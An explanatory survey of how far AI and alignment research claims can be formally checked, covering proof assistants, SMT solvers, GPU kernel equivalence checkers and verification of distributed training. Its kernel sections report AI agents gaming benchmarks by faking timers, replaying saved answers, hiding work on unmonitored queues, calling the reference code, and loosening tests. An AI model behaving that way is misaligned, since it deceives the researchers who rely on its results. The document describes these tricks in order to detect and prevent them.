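# How much AI and alignment research can be stated as formally checkable claims

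## What makes a research claim formally checkable

Formal verification means writing a claim in a language with exact rules and having a program check whether it holds. Engineers apply it to processor designs, compilers and cryptographic code, and mathematicians apply it to proofs too long or intricate for a referee to check with confidence. The method is decades old, but it has become more pressing because AI systems now produce research faster than people can read it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts at once. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) reports that, by the release's own count, only about 42% of the main results had a version written for a proof-checking program.

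AI research is only partly mathematics. A project may produce a faster program, the record of a training run, a theorem, an explanation of what happens inside a network or, in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend), a judgement that a new model is safe to release. A program can fully check some of these results. For others, nobody knows how to specify what a program should check. A single paper often contains both kinds.

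### Six terms and a small example

Suppose an algorithm receives the numbers 252 and 198 and returns 18 as their greatest common divisor. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) explains checking with this kind of problem, which is small enough to illustrate all the necessary terms.

A *specification* is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what an output must satisfy, for example "g divides both 252 and 198, and no larger whole number does". A *verifier* is a program that accepts or rejects an output against a specification without relying on trust in its producer. In this example, a dozen lines of code could check the output g = 18. A *certificate* is extra data that lets the verifier check the claim with less computation than finding the result afresh. The integers 4 and −5 are a certificate for g = 18, since 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. The verifier confirms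 by division that 18 divides both numbers, and by multiplication that the equation holds. Any number that divides 252 and 198 also divides the right-hand side, and so divides 18, which rules out a larger common divisor without a search for one.

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim. One that tested the equation but skipped the divisions would be unsound. It would accept 36, because 36 = 8 × 252 − 10 × 198, even though 36 does not divide 198. The *trusted base* is the code, hardware and assumptions that must be right for a verifier's acceptance to be reliable. Here it consists of the dozen lines, the compiler that translated them and the processor's arithmetic. The idea of a trusted base comes from computer security, where John Rushby introduced it in 1981, according to *QED at Large* (2020).

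*Fidelity* is whether the formal statement matches what the researcher meant by the informal one. If she wants the largest number that divides three measurements but includes only two of them in the specification, the verifier correctly accepts 18 for those two, but 18 is not the answer for all three.

### Proof assistants and solvers

A *proof assistant* such as Lean is software in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs as code. Lean's outer layers expand the steps the author supplies into a complete deduction, and a small program called the kernel checks that deduction against the axioms and rules of the logic. The outer layers are complex and may contain mistakes, but *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the kernel rejects an invalid proof whatever produced it. A mathematician can therefore accept a proof from a language model without trusting the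 model. The kernel is also code, though, and has had bugs. *Lean4Lean* (2024) says that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel, but that developers later introduced a few when they added features for speed. It recommends independent checkers as part of the remedy.

An *SMT solver* (satisfiability modulo theories) does not need its user to supply a proof. It takes a formula about numbers, arrays or bit patterns and searches for values that make the formula true. *Partial Automation of Verification Condition Proving for Reflex Programs (Draft)* (2026) gives the possible answers: "sat", with such values; "unsat", when none exist; and "unknown", when the solver runs out of methods or time. To compare two programs, one asks the solver for an input that makes their outputs differ, as *Comparison of Syntactic and Semantic Representations of Programs in Neural Embeddings* (2020) does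 with two short functions. If the answer is "unsat", the programs give the same output on every valid input. Proving this is called *equivalence checking*.

When a solver answers "sat", it gives values that anyone can test. An "unsat" answer on its own gives nothing to check, yet it is usually the one people want, because it means that no input breaks the program. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, therefore accepts "unsat" only with a certificate. His example has four conditions on two true-or-false variables: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", and "not x or not y". If x is false, "x or y" forces y to be true, and "x or not y" fails. So x must be true, but then "not x or y" forces y to be true, and "not x or not y" fails. The certificate records these two steps, which rule out every combination of values, and a small checker can follow them without searching. While building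 such checkers, Philipp found soundness defects in five solvers and three existing proof checkers.

Solvers are automatic, but they tend to prove narrower results. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026), a paper on cryptographic hardware, compares an earlier solver result for one parameter value, q = 5, with a Lean proof that covers every positive q. The solvers, Z3 and CVC5, each have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and nobody has verified them.

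### Three questions to put to a claim

A research claim is formally checkable if someone can state it in a formal language, a verifier can check that statement with a reasonable amount of time and computation, and the statement captures what the researcher wanted to know.

Stating a claim formally means defining every word in it. Mathematicians do this routinely, and AI researchers sometimes can. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) describes a 9.5-hour run in which a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced theorems, along with Lean versions of them, about multi-head attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different positions in a text. The claim "the model has become more helpful" can't be stated formally, because researchers have no definition of "helpful" that they would accept in its place.

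Some precise claims are impractical to check because they require too much computation. For example, the obvious way to check "This code, run on this data from this random seed, yields these weights" is to train the model again. Trusting more software can sometimes make a check faster. Lean can run a long calculation much faster as compiled machine code, but the user must then trust the whole compiler as well as Lean's kernel. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) does not allow this shortcut and instead splits its calculation into pieces that the kernel can evaluate directly.

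The hardest of these to settle is whether the formal statement means what the researcher intended, and no tool settles it. Eigner and his co-authors distinguish the claim in the paper, the artefact that somebody runs (a formal theorem, a script, a simulation) and the verdict that comes back. A good tool ensures that the verdict is correct for the artefact, but not that the artefact expresses the claim. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how small the difference between a claim and its formal version can look, using the textbook theorem that every continuous function on a non-empty compact set (roughly, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. One Lean version is faithful. Another omits the condition that the set be non-empty, which makes it false, since an empty set has no point at which to attain a maximum. A third replaces "there is a point at least as high as all the others" with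 "for each point there is one at least as high", which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. Current systems that translate mathematics into Lean accept all of them as valid output.

A better program can catch some such errors, but *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives a reason why it cannot certify their absence. A faithful specification must allow every behaviour the user intends and no others, and only the user knows which behaviours those are. Agreement between several AI systems does not help much because, as Eigner and colleagues point out, systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree about it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a practical case in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks given to a group of cooperating agents passed through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. The same paper notes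 that a statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so a person who reads only those still avoids most of the work.

### Four grades of trust

When one of the three answers is no, researchers fall back on weaker grounds. Roughly, these come in four grades.

1. *Proof.* A sound verifier has accepted the formal statement. The reader still has to trust the base and judge fidelity.
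2. *Re-execution, or a cryptographic record, of a computation.* Somebody runs the same program on the same data and gets the same output, or the producer supplies a tamper-evident record from which others can confirm what ran. Either way the evidence concerns one computation, and any general lesson drawn from it needs support from elsewhere.
3. *A statistical test on fresh data.* Researchers fix the claim first, then draw new examples or make new runs and report an estimate with its error. The result holds with some probability, for the population they sampled.
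4. *Replication and expert judgement.* Other people repeat the work with their own code and materials, and people who know the field decide what it amounts to.

The order reflects how little the reader must take on trust, not how useful the result is. A decent experiment on the question that matters is more useful than a proof of a statement that doesn't address it.

Most papers mix grades, and a paper's overall grade is that of the weakest part its result depends on. Tian and Narayanan (2026) make the same point in *From Formulation to Articulation*, using finer scales for mathematical work done with AI. They grade analytical reasoning from A-0 (nobody has completely checked it), through checks by the authors and by outside experts, to A-3 (a proof assistant has checked it). They grade numerical evidence separately, from N-0 to N-3. If a theorem reduces to a finite calculation that a program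 certifies exactly, the theorem is still provisional until someone checks the reduction.

### An invented abstract, claim by claim

The following abstract is made up, but each sentence in it is of a familiar type.

> Our GPU kernel for attention is correct and 1.8 times faster than the standard one. We prove that our optimizer converges at rate 1/T. A change to the training recipe lowers validation loss by 0.02. We find a circuit that explains how the model closes brackets. The resulting model is more honest.

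A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Calling one "correct" can mean that it returns the same output as a plain reference program on every valid input, a claim that can reach the grade of proof through equivalence checking. The proof doesn't cover anything the specification idealises, typically the rounding of numbers, and it doesn't detect mistakes in the reference program. The claim that a kernel is "1.8 times faster" falls under re-execution, which means running both programs on the same machine and timing them. The figure may change on another chip or with longer inputs, so a careful reader would limit the claim to the hardware and input sizes tested.

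An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. A convergence claim about one might be that, for every convex function (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips) whose slope changes smoothly, the optimizer gets within C/T of the minimum value after T steps, where C is a constant fixed in advance. This is an ordinary theorem and can be proved in Lean. But the function minimized in training a neural network is not convex, so the theorem can be correct and still leave open whether anyone should train a network with this optimizer.

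Validation loss measures a model's prediction error on text kept out of training. Re-running two training runs can check that they ended at 2.31 and 2.29. The claim that the new recipe lowers the loss is broader and needs a statistical test, because runs of the same recipe vary with the random seed. If the losses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.014, and a useless change would appear to lower the loss by 0.02 or more about 8% of the time. With five runs of each recipe, the standard error of the difference between the averages falls to about 0.006, and chance alone would produce such a gain less than once in a thousand trials. The held-out text must also be fresh, because a team that tries fifty changes on the same text and reports the best has partly selected for luck. Even a result that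 meets these conditions applies only to the model size and data tested.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour, such as closing brackets. They can test statistically whether the circuit is enough to produce that behaviour by switching off all other components and counting how often the model still closes its brackets on new prompts. The claim that the circuit explains the behaviour is stronger, because other components might do the same job on other text, and researchers may disagree about whether a list of components is an explanation at all. Checking that claim therefore requires replication and expert judgement.

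Honesty is the hardest case to check formally. It has no accepted specification, so researchers measure a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for the property they care about, such as the share of test questions that the model answers in line with what it appears to know. Testing on fresh questions can show that the score rose. Experts must again judge whether a higher score means a more honest model, including in situations unlike the test, and the claim depends almost entirely on that judgement.

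All five sentences sound equally confident in the abstract. Eigner and his co-authors propose distinguishing them by using "proved" only for a general proof or an exact certificate, "checked on examples" for particular cases, and "numerically supported" for approximate computation.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places alignment tasks on a spectrum taken from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The spectrum runs from *crisp tasks*, which have clear success criteria that experts agree on, to *fuzzy tasks*, which lack such criteria. Crisp tasks include proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment, while deciding what a paper implies is a fuzzy task.

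Formally checkable claims are only a subset of crisp ones. For example, everyone can agree on how to measure validation loss, even though no theorem settles what it will be. Fuzzy judgments can also be easy to make, as when people recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to specify what counts as one. Work that looks crisp can still depend on fuzzy decisions. Bowkis and colleagues observe that an agent's automated search for ways to make a model misbehave depends on decisions about which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

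In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They check whether a metric improved in "number-go-up" research, judge experiments and hypotheses by established methods in "normal science", and mostly have to rely on thinking in conceptual research. Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because its methods of evaluation are strong. He is optimistic about automating any research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, but on the grades above, much of that research would rest on statistics and replication rather than proof.

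### Three ways of counting

The share of AI research that is formally checkable depends on what is counted. Tian and Narayanan raise the same difficulty about dividing credit between humans and machines, since measuring contributions by time spent, number of proof steps or importance to the result can give very different percentages.

A reader could go through a paper, count its claims and grade each one. *ScientistOne* (2026), which proposes that every claim in a machine-written paper should trace back to recorded evidence, separates claims about citations, numbers, methods and conclusions. The total depends on how finely the reader divides the text. The first sentence of the invented abstract contains two claims with different grades, and a long proof could count as one claim or as several hundred lemmas.

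One can count hours of work, but this gives more weight to tasks that take longer. Leike, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that his field spends only a very small fraction of its time on decisions of research taste. Counting hours would give those decisions almost no weight, though one of them may determine whether the rest of the work was worth doing.

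Another way to count claims is to weight each one by how much a decision would change if it turned out false. The weights depend on who is deciding. A company about to release the model in the invented abstract might care more about the honesty claim than about everything else in it, while a company that rents out graphics processors would care only about the first sentence.

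## Optimized GPU kernels

A graphics processor (GPU) runs a kernel as thousands of parallel copies, or threads, each working on its own part of the data. In a matrix multiplication, each thread might compute one cell of the result. The hardware groups threads into blocks of up to 1,024, and the threads in a block share a small, fast memory. Threads can run at different speeds, so the programmer has to add barriers, points where threads wait for one another. If a barrier is missing, a thread may read a number before another thread has written it, but too many barriers make the kernel slow.

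Training and serving language models takes so much GPU time that even a modest speed-up saves a lot of money. Optimizing kernels also suits AI agents, because an agent can write a kernel, run it, time it and try again without waiting for a person to judge the result. Much of the research uses KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. Each task provides a short program in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, and the goal is to write a GPU kernel that computes the same thing faster. The 100 tasks in Level 1 each involve a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and tasks in the higher levels combine several.

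The PyTorch program is a natural specification for equivalence checking, since it already defines the correct output and is usually a few lines that a person can read. It is harder to show that the kernel gives the same output on every valid input, because tests cover only a few inputs and proofs usually ignore rounding.

### What tests miss

Most kernel benchmarks run the kernel and the reference on a few random inputs and compare the outputs. *DRTriton* (2026), which trains a model to write kernels, uses five. In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) examined how well KernelBench's tests find bugs. The worst case they describe is softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1 by dividing each number's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials.

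KernelBench tests softmax on a single random matrix with 393,216 numbers in each row, all between 0 and 1, and allows an error of about 0.0001 in each output. The exponentials in such a row are at most 2.72 each and sum to at least 393,216, so no correct output exceeds 0.000007. A kernel that writes zero everywhere therefore passes, as do one that skips half of the outputs, one that stores every value one place too far to the right, and one with a missing synchronization barrier.

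The tests also reject correct kernels. When Martínez and Sorensen used the textbook matrix-multiplication loop for one KernelBench task, its output differed from PyTorch's by as much as 53.5. The loop adds about a million products in a different order from PyTorch, so the rounding errors build up differently. Compensated summation, which tracks the rounding error and corrects for it, reduced the difference to about 0.03.

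*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used harder tests that removed most of the cheating but still let some incorrect kernels through. It added hidden inputs and a fairer speed comparison, then had two language models audit the 453 kernels that still passed and beat PyTorch. Both models flagged six kernels, four of which were genuine cheats. One model alone flagged eight more, in which the algebra was wrong but the outputs happened to fall within tolerance on the hidden inputs.

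Some bugs appear only under conditions that a tester may not think of. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) describes a kernel by GPT-4.1 that compiled and passed repeated tests despite such a bug. The kernel processes numbers four at a time. If the input length is not a multiple of four, it mishandles the numbers left over, and threads from different blocks write to the same place.

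An agent under pressure to score well may also avoid the task altogether. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six tricks that a model found during training. One was to call the ordinary PyTorch operation and pass its result through a kernel that only copies it. The output is correct, so a proof of equivalence would not expose this trick either. The specification would also have to require that the new kernel do the computation.

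### How Volta compares two kernels

In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026) present Volta, which they describe as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. Volta compares a reference kernel with an optimized one, regardless of how the optimized one was produced. Both are in PTX, the lowest-level language that NVIDIA documents for its processors. Volta runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers to get a formula for every output, then checks whether the two sets of formulas are equal.

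The worked example is softmax on four numbers with four threads. In the reference kernel, each thread computes the exponential of one input and writes it to a shared buffer. All four threads wait at a barrier, then each adds up the whole buffer and divides its own exponential by the sum.

The optimized version comes from FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention, and does without the buffer. Each thread reads the inputs one at a time and keeps two numbers, the largest input so far, m, and a running sum, d. When it reads a new input v, it sets m′ to the larger of m and v and updates the sum:

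d ← d · exp(m − m′) + exp(v − m′)

At the end, m is the largest of all the inputs, and thread i returns exp(xᵢ − m) / d. Subtracting m keeps the exponentials small enough for the hardware to represent.

Suppose the inputs are 0, ln 2, ln 3 and ln 4, whose exponentials are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The reference kernel adds these exponentials to get 10 and returns 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. In the optimized kernel, d takes the values 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and m ends at ln 4. The first output is (1/4) / 2.5 = 0.1 and the last is 1 / 2.5 = 0.4, which match the reference kernel. A test can show that the kernels agree on these four numbers. Volta represents the inputs as variables x₀, x₁, x₂ and x₃, without assigning them values.

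Volta runs the threads in one schedule, with thread 0 running until it reaches a barrier, then thread 1, and so on. It records which threads have read or written each cell of memory since they last synchronized. A *data race* occurs when a thread reads a cell without first synchronizing with the thread that last wrote it, or writes to a cell without first synchronizing with its last writer and its earlier readers. The result may then depend on which thread reaches the cell first. If someone deletes the barrier from the reference softmax, thread 0 reads cell 1 of the buffer, thread 1 then writes to it, and Volta reports a race. If every thread is waiting and no barrier can open, Volta reports a deadlock.

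**Why one schedule is enough.** A GPU may run the threads in any order. Once the four threads pass the barrier, the 16 reads with which they add up the buffer can alone happen in about 63 million different orders. Volta needs to try only one because of a result that Driscoll and colleagues call confluence: if two runs of a kernel start in the same state and take different steps, both can continue to a common state. The proof uses the fact that when two threads can each take a step and the steps don't conflict, taking them in either order leads to the same state. Many swaps of this kind turn one schedule into any other. The proof also treats a reported race as a possible outcome, so Volta can't miss a race because of the schedule it happens to choose. If its single run finishes without a race or a deadlock, every other schedule finishes with the same formulas.

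The team checked the confluence lemma in Agda, a proof assistant, and proved the surrounding theorems on paper. The trusted base still includes both the Rust program that implements the method and the NVIDIA software that turns PTX into machine code after the check.

**Comparing the formulas.** For the first output, the reference kernel yields

exp(x₀) / (exp(x₀) + exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + exp(x₃))

and the optimized kernel yields exp(x₀ − M₃) / D, where

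D = ((exp(x₀ − M₁) + exp(x₁ − M₁)) · exp(M₁ − M₂) + exp(x₂ − M₂)) · exp(M₂ − M₃) + exp(x₃ − M₃)

Here M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the largest of the first two, three and four inputs, respectively. Multiplying out the brackets cancels M₁ and M₂, so D equals exp(−M₃) times the sum in the reference formula. The factor exp(−M₃) then cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction.

Volta does this algebra mechanically. It rewrites each formula as a ratio of sums, in which every term is a polynomial times the exponential of a polynomial, and checks that the difference between the two formulas cancels term by term. For this to settle the matter, two sums that look different after the rewriting must never turn out to be equal. Driscoll and colleagues prove that if the exponents h₁, …, hₘ are all different (after moving any constant part into the polynomial in front), then

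p₁ · exp(h₁) + … + pₘ · exp(hₘ)

is zero everywhere only if every polynomial p is zero. With one variable, the idea is to divide by the exponential that grows fastest. As the variable increases, all the other terms shrink to nothing, so the polynomial that remains must also shrink to nothing, and only the zero polynomial does that. One can then remove the term and repeat the argument. With several variables, the proof replaces each by a random multiple of a single one.

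The theorem covers addition, multiplication and exponentials, but not exponentials inside other exponentials, which arise when one softmax feeds into another. Volta simplifies these where it can, but it may fail to show that two such formulas are equal, and so reject a correct kernel.

### What Volta has checked

The following times include both running the kernels on symbols and comparing the formulas.

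| Kernels | Outcome | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Seven from an NVIDIA tutorial on adding up numbers | Four accepted, three rejected for races | Under 0.01 seconds |
| Seven from a tutorial on matrix multiplication | All accepted | 2 to 2¼ minutes |
| Three versions of FlashAttention | All accepted | About 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| One convolution written by a language model | Accepted | 46 seconds |
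| Three matrix multiplications written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | All accepted | 42 to 53 seconds |

The three rejected kernels come from a much-cited tutorial. They rely on neighbouring threads staying in step without a barrier, which NVIDIA has since told programmers not to assume. They could pass every test on an older system and fail on a newer one.

The convolution is the most relevant case for automated research because a language model optimized it. After 13 rounds, it ran at about 1.8 times PyTorch's speed, and Volta proved the final version equivalent to a simple reference. While working on the convolution, the researchers found code in which 64 threads read from a 48-entry array. On the GPUs they tried, the extra reads return zero without crashing, and NVIDIA's own checking tool can miss the error. Volta reports it, which is useful because later hardware may behave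 differently.

Driscoll and colleagues also gave the comparison step to Z3, the general-purpose solver, one output at a time. Z3 succeeded on all 18 kernels without exponentials. For a typical matrix multiplication, it took about 47 milliseconds. Volta took about 385 milliseconds for the first output but only about 17 for a typical later one, because it reused earlier work. On the three versions of FlashAttention, Z3 returned "unknown" after three seconds. Given the rule exp(x) · exp(y) = exp(x + y), it ran for more than five minutes and again returned "unknown". Volta took about 6.4 seconds for the first output and 0.09 seconds for a typical later one.

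Volta achieves this by limiting the kernels it handles. It needs the number of threads, the array sizes and the direction of every branch in advance, so a proof for matrices of size 4,096 doesn't cover size 4,095. It can't verify kernels that sort numbers or pick out the largest few, because what they do next depends on the data. It also doesn't support square roots or asynchronous operations, in which a thread starts a task and continues without waiting. Other tools are extending the range of kernels that researchers can verify. *SentryWard* (2026), for example, addresses kernels in which different groups of threads do different jobs.

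Volta also compares only the first block of each kernel and assumes that the remaining blocks behave the same way. This assumption is reasonable for most code written in good faith, but the restriction matters more when an agent wrote the kernel, because Volta would miss a special case in a later block, such as block 7. Checking every block would catch it, but could take too much computation for large models. Even then, the method can't handle an optimization that moves work from one block to another. It also compares only single kernels, so it doesn't check how a whole training run divides its work among processors.

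### Real numbers and rounded ones

Volta treats array values as real numbers, whereas the hardware uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Almost every optimization changes the order of additions, so a checker that required identical digits would reject almost every optimized kernel. Volta therefore ignores rounding, following the convention that programmers and compilers already use when they optimize.

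The softmax example shows how much this leaves out. M₃ cancels from the formula, so the proof would also hold if the kernel subtracted a different number or nothing at all. But if one input is 100, its exponential is too large for single precision and becomes infinity. The reference kernel then divides infinity by infinity and returns an error value, while the optimized kernel returns the right answer, yet Volta proves the two equivalent. An agent could just as easily introduce this error by removing the subtraction from a good kernel, and the proof would still hold.

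Volta also treats a conversion from one number format to another as having no effect, so a kernel could do its arithmetic in 16 bits, convert the result back to 32 and still pass. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how close kernels come to the limits of the hardware, found that this was the most common exploit by agents, appearing in 259 submissions (6.4% of the total).

Driscoll and colleagues reject the idea of proving a limit on the rounding error, because contrived inputs can make the worst-case error huge. The usual bound on the error of a sum depends on the number of terms and their combined magnitude, even if the terms largely cancel and the answer is small. For a million products added one after another in single precision, the bound is roughly 7% of their combined magnitude. If the products were positive and similar in size, a kernel could leave out one in twenty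 and stay within that bound. Actual errors are usually far smaller because many of the rounding errors offset one another. A bound tight enough to catch bugs would therefore need an assumption about which inputs occur in practice, and that assumption would need evidence.

Some researchers are trying to reason about floating-point numbers directly. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) does so with Lean and the program verifier VerCors. It reports AI-written kernels that pass both ordinary tests and verification over real numbers or integers, but still violate the specification.

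Formal checking can also be stricter than the user needs. In *Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker*, Taneja, St. John and Serrino (2026) found a kernel in which a constant had lost some of its digits. The resulting error was about a hundredth of what a typical test allows. The kernel differs from its reference, but someone still has to decide whether a difference that small matters.

### Counting verified kernels

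Volta's successes come from kernels its authors selected. Other projects report results on KernelBench Level 1, but their figures measure different things and aren't directly comparable.

Chatterjee and colleagues started with 100 kernels that a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, had written for the Level 1 tasks. In their system, ProofWright, an AI agent adds annotations for VerCors that specify which thread may use which part of memory. VerCors allows each memory cell one unit of permission. A thread needs the whole unit to write and only a fraction of it to read, so if the total never exceeds one, no thread can write to a cell while another is using it. A wrong annotation normally makes the proof fail, so the check doesn't depend on the agent being reliable.

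Chatterjee and colleagues proved in this way that 74 of the 100 kernels are free of data races and never access memory outside their arrays. The other 26 may also be safe. In 17 cases, the solver behind VerCors was unstable, sometimes failing on correct code and succeeding once the researchers simplified it slightly. In the other nine, the agent didn't find suitable annotations. The agent verified no kernels without a collection of worked examples and a guide built up from earlier proofs.

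A kernel can be memory-safe and free of races but still compute the wrong result, for example a softmax that writes only zeros. ProofWright proved full equivalence to the PyTorch program for 14 of the 100 kernels, all simple operations in which each thread computes one output from one input. In three more cases, it proved equivalence for one of the two kernels involved.

Even those 14 proofs involve a step that no program checks. ProofWright translates the PyTorch program into Rocq, another proof assistant, and a language model then turns the Rocq statement into an annotation for VerCors. The researchers compared the annotation with the Rocq statement by hand. The paper's example of ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, shows why this step matters. The Rocq version correctly computes ReLU as (x + |x|) / 2, but the annotation and kernel printed in the paper both omit the brackets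 and compute x + |x| / 2. For x = 2, this gives 3 instead of 2. It may only be a printing error, but a verifier that compared that kernel with that annotation would not detect it, because the two match.

Taneja and colleagues proved 16 optimized Level 1 kernels equivalent to their originals and found bugs in two that had passed numerical tests. Their checker reduces both programs to formulas and passes them to Z3. It works on kernels without loops, so the 16 successes are all among simple kernels and don't give a success rate for Level 1 as a whole.

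Martínez and Sorensen report verified solutions to all 100 Level 1 tasks. The solutions are new kernels that AI agents wrote in Kuiper, a language in which the programmer states what a kernel should compute and supplies the proof along with the code. The result shows that agents can produce a verified kernel for each task, but not that the kernels they usually write are correct. The new kernels are slower than hand-tuned ones, and a few technical proofs are still missing.

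The 100 specifications vary in strength. Some of them (14 according to the paper's text, 22 according to its appendix) require exactly the right floating-point output. The rest require only that the output approximate the ideal real-number answer, with no limit on the error. The two versions of matrix multiplication described earlier, one off by 53.5 and the other by 0.03, satisfy the same specification.

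The agents also tried to cheat while writing verified code. Early on, some submitted wrappers that just called the PyTorch reference, or wrote their own tests with looser tolerances. Martínez and Sorensen banned these practices in writing, searched the code for commands that skip a proof, and had a person review every solution, partly to check that the agent hadn't proved something too weak to be useful.

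*LARK* (2026) uses a different benchmark, KernelCraft, and again compares kernels with PyTorch under exact arithmetic. It reports proofs for 10 of 12 Level 1 kernels and all five Level 2 kernels. It also sampled 10 kernels from widely used open-source software for running language models, verified nine and found a previously unknown data race in the tenth. The sample is small, but none of the other projects comes as close to measuring how well verification works on code already in use.

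### Measuring speed

None of these proofs shows that a kernel is fast, so someone still has to time it. A proof does rule out false speed-ups that come from skipping the required computation. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) recounts an episode involving Sakana AI's kernel-writing system, the AI CUDA Engineer, in which follow-up work showed that kernels could pass KernelBench's checks with apparent speed-ups of 50 to 120 times by methods such as storing the answers for particular inputs. A kernel that stores answers would fail an equivalence check because it gives wrong answers on other inputs.

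A kernel can compute the right answer and still be reported as faster than it is. *SOL-ExecBench* rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for exploits of all kinds. In 134 of them, the agent had replaced the timing functions with versions that reported shorter times. Another 67 saved the right answers during the correctness check and replayed them during the timed run. A further 100 moved the work to a separate queue of GPU commands that the timer didn't monitor. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) explains that this last exploit works because the timer records little more than the time it takes to start the kernel, and the hidden work finishes before the correctness check runs, so the output is right.

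A benchmark can keep a kernel from tampering with the timer by running the timer in a separate process, as *RealisticTritonBench* does. *CANN Bench* (2026) gives credit for speed only if it can validate the output and confirm that the measured time belongs to the kernel under test. A benchmark also has to time the same code that the verifier checked. A proof about a kernel doesn't help if the surrounding program replays a saved answer instead of running the kernel.

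A speed-up also depends on the baseline. PyTorch can multiply matrices in TF32, a lower-precision number format that runs much faster on recent NVIDIA chips. If a new kernel uses TF32 and PyTorch doesn't, part of the measured speed-up comes from the format, and PyTorch users could get that part by changing a setting. *KernelBench-Verified* therefore uses TF32 for its PyTorch baseline.

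## Reports of training runs

AI research papers often depend on a sentence like this invented one, which contains four claims: "We trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs with our new data-selection method, and it scored 73.1% on a reasoning test, 2.7 points above the old method."

1. The program that ran on the 512 GPUs computes the model that the researchers defined.
2. The run took place as stated, with that program, that data and those settings.
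3. The finished model scores 73.1% on the test.
4. The new method caused the gain of 2.7 points.

Researchers can establish the claim about the program by equivalence checking, much as they can for a GPU kernel. The claims about the run and the score concern single events, and re-execution or a cryptographic record can support them. The claim that the method helps also covers other runs, most of which nobody will carry out, so assessing it takes statistics and judgement.

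### From one device to thousands

Researchers usually define a model as if it would run on a single enormous processor. An engineer or an automatic tool then divides the work among many GPUs. Data parallelism gives different training examples to different groups of GPUs, tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs, and pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs. Large runs combine all three, and the GPUs have to exchange partial results at the right times.

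Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, searched the records of three training systems and counted 79 bugs specific to splitting training across devices. Many such bugs are silent, so training appears normal for weeks. In one case, developers and users of the Megatron-LM library needed months of discussion to find an error in how the loss was scaled. Ordinary testing doesn't help much, because rounding makes a parallel run differ slightly from a single-device run even when both are correct. The largest models can't run on a single device at all, so there is no such result to compare against.

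TrainVerify compares the single-device definition with the execution plan, which lists every operation and data exchange in one training iteration. The two are equivalent if, for every input, each array in the single-device definition equals the result of copying, joining or adding the matching pieces on the GPUs as the plan specifies.

The paper's example is one step of backpropagation through a single layer on four GPUs. GPUs 0 and 1 handle the first half of the training examples, and GPUs 2 and 3 handle the second half. Suppose that for one example in the second half, the layer has to compute 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. GPU 2 computes 1 × 3 = 3 and GPU 3 computes 2 × 4 = 8. An operation called all-reduce then adds the two results and gives 11 to both GPUs. If the plan omits the all-reduce, GPU 2 continues with 3 and GPU 3 with 8. If the plan includes all four GPUs in the all-reduce, the sum also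 includes numbers from the first half of the examples. In both cases, the values on GPUs 2 and 3 differ from the value in the single-device definition.

Like Volta, TrainVerify replaces the numbers with symbols and ignores rounding. It uses the solver Z3 to prove that the required equations hold for all values, and returns a counterexample if they don't.

The formulas for a whole language model are far too large for a solver, so Lu and colleagues reduce the problem in two ways.

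TrainVerify divides both the original computation and the plan that splits it across GPUs into stages, cutting at points where it has a record of how an array in the original corresponds to pieces on the GPUs. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs match and proves that the outputs match. If every stage passes, the two versions match from the first input to the final weight update. TrainVerify can check the stages at the same time because it accepts the plan only if all of them pass.

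A single stage of a large model may still contain millions of variables, so TrainVerify checks each stage on tiny arrays. This works because every entry in a matrix product follows the same formula, and the positions of the inputs it uses shift by a constant amount from one output entry to the next. The positions therefore follow a straight line, and two such lines that agree at positions 0 and 1 agree everywhere. The arrays must still be large enough for each sum to have at least two terms, since otherwise there is no addition to check. Lu and colleagues prove that, for operations with this regular structure, equivalence on the small arrays implies equivalence at full size. They treat exceptions, such as picking the largest few values, separately.

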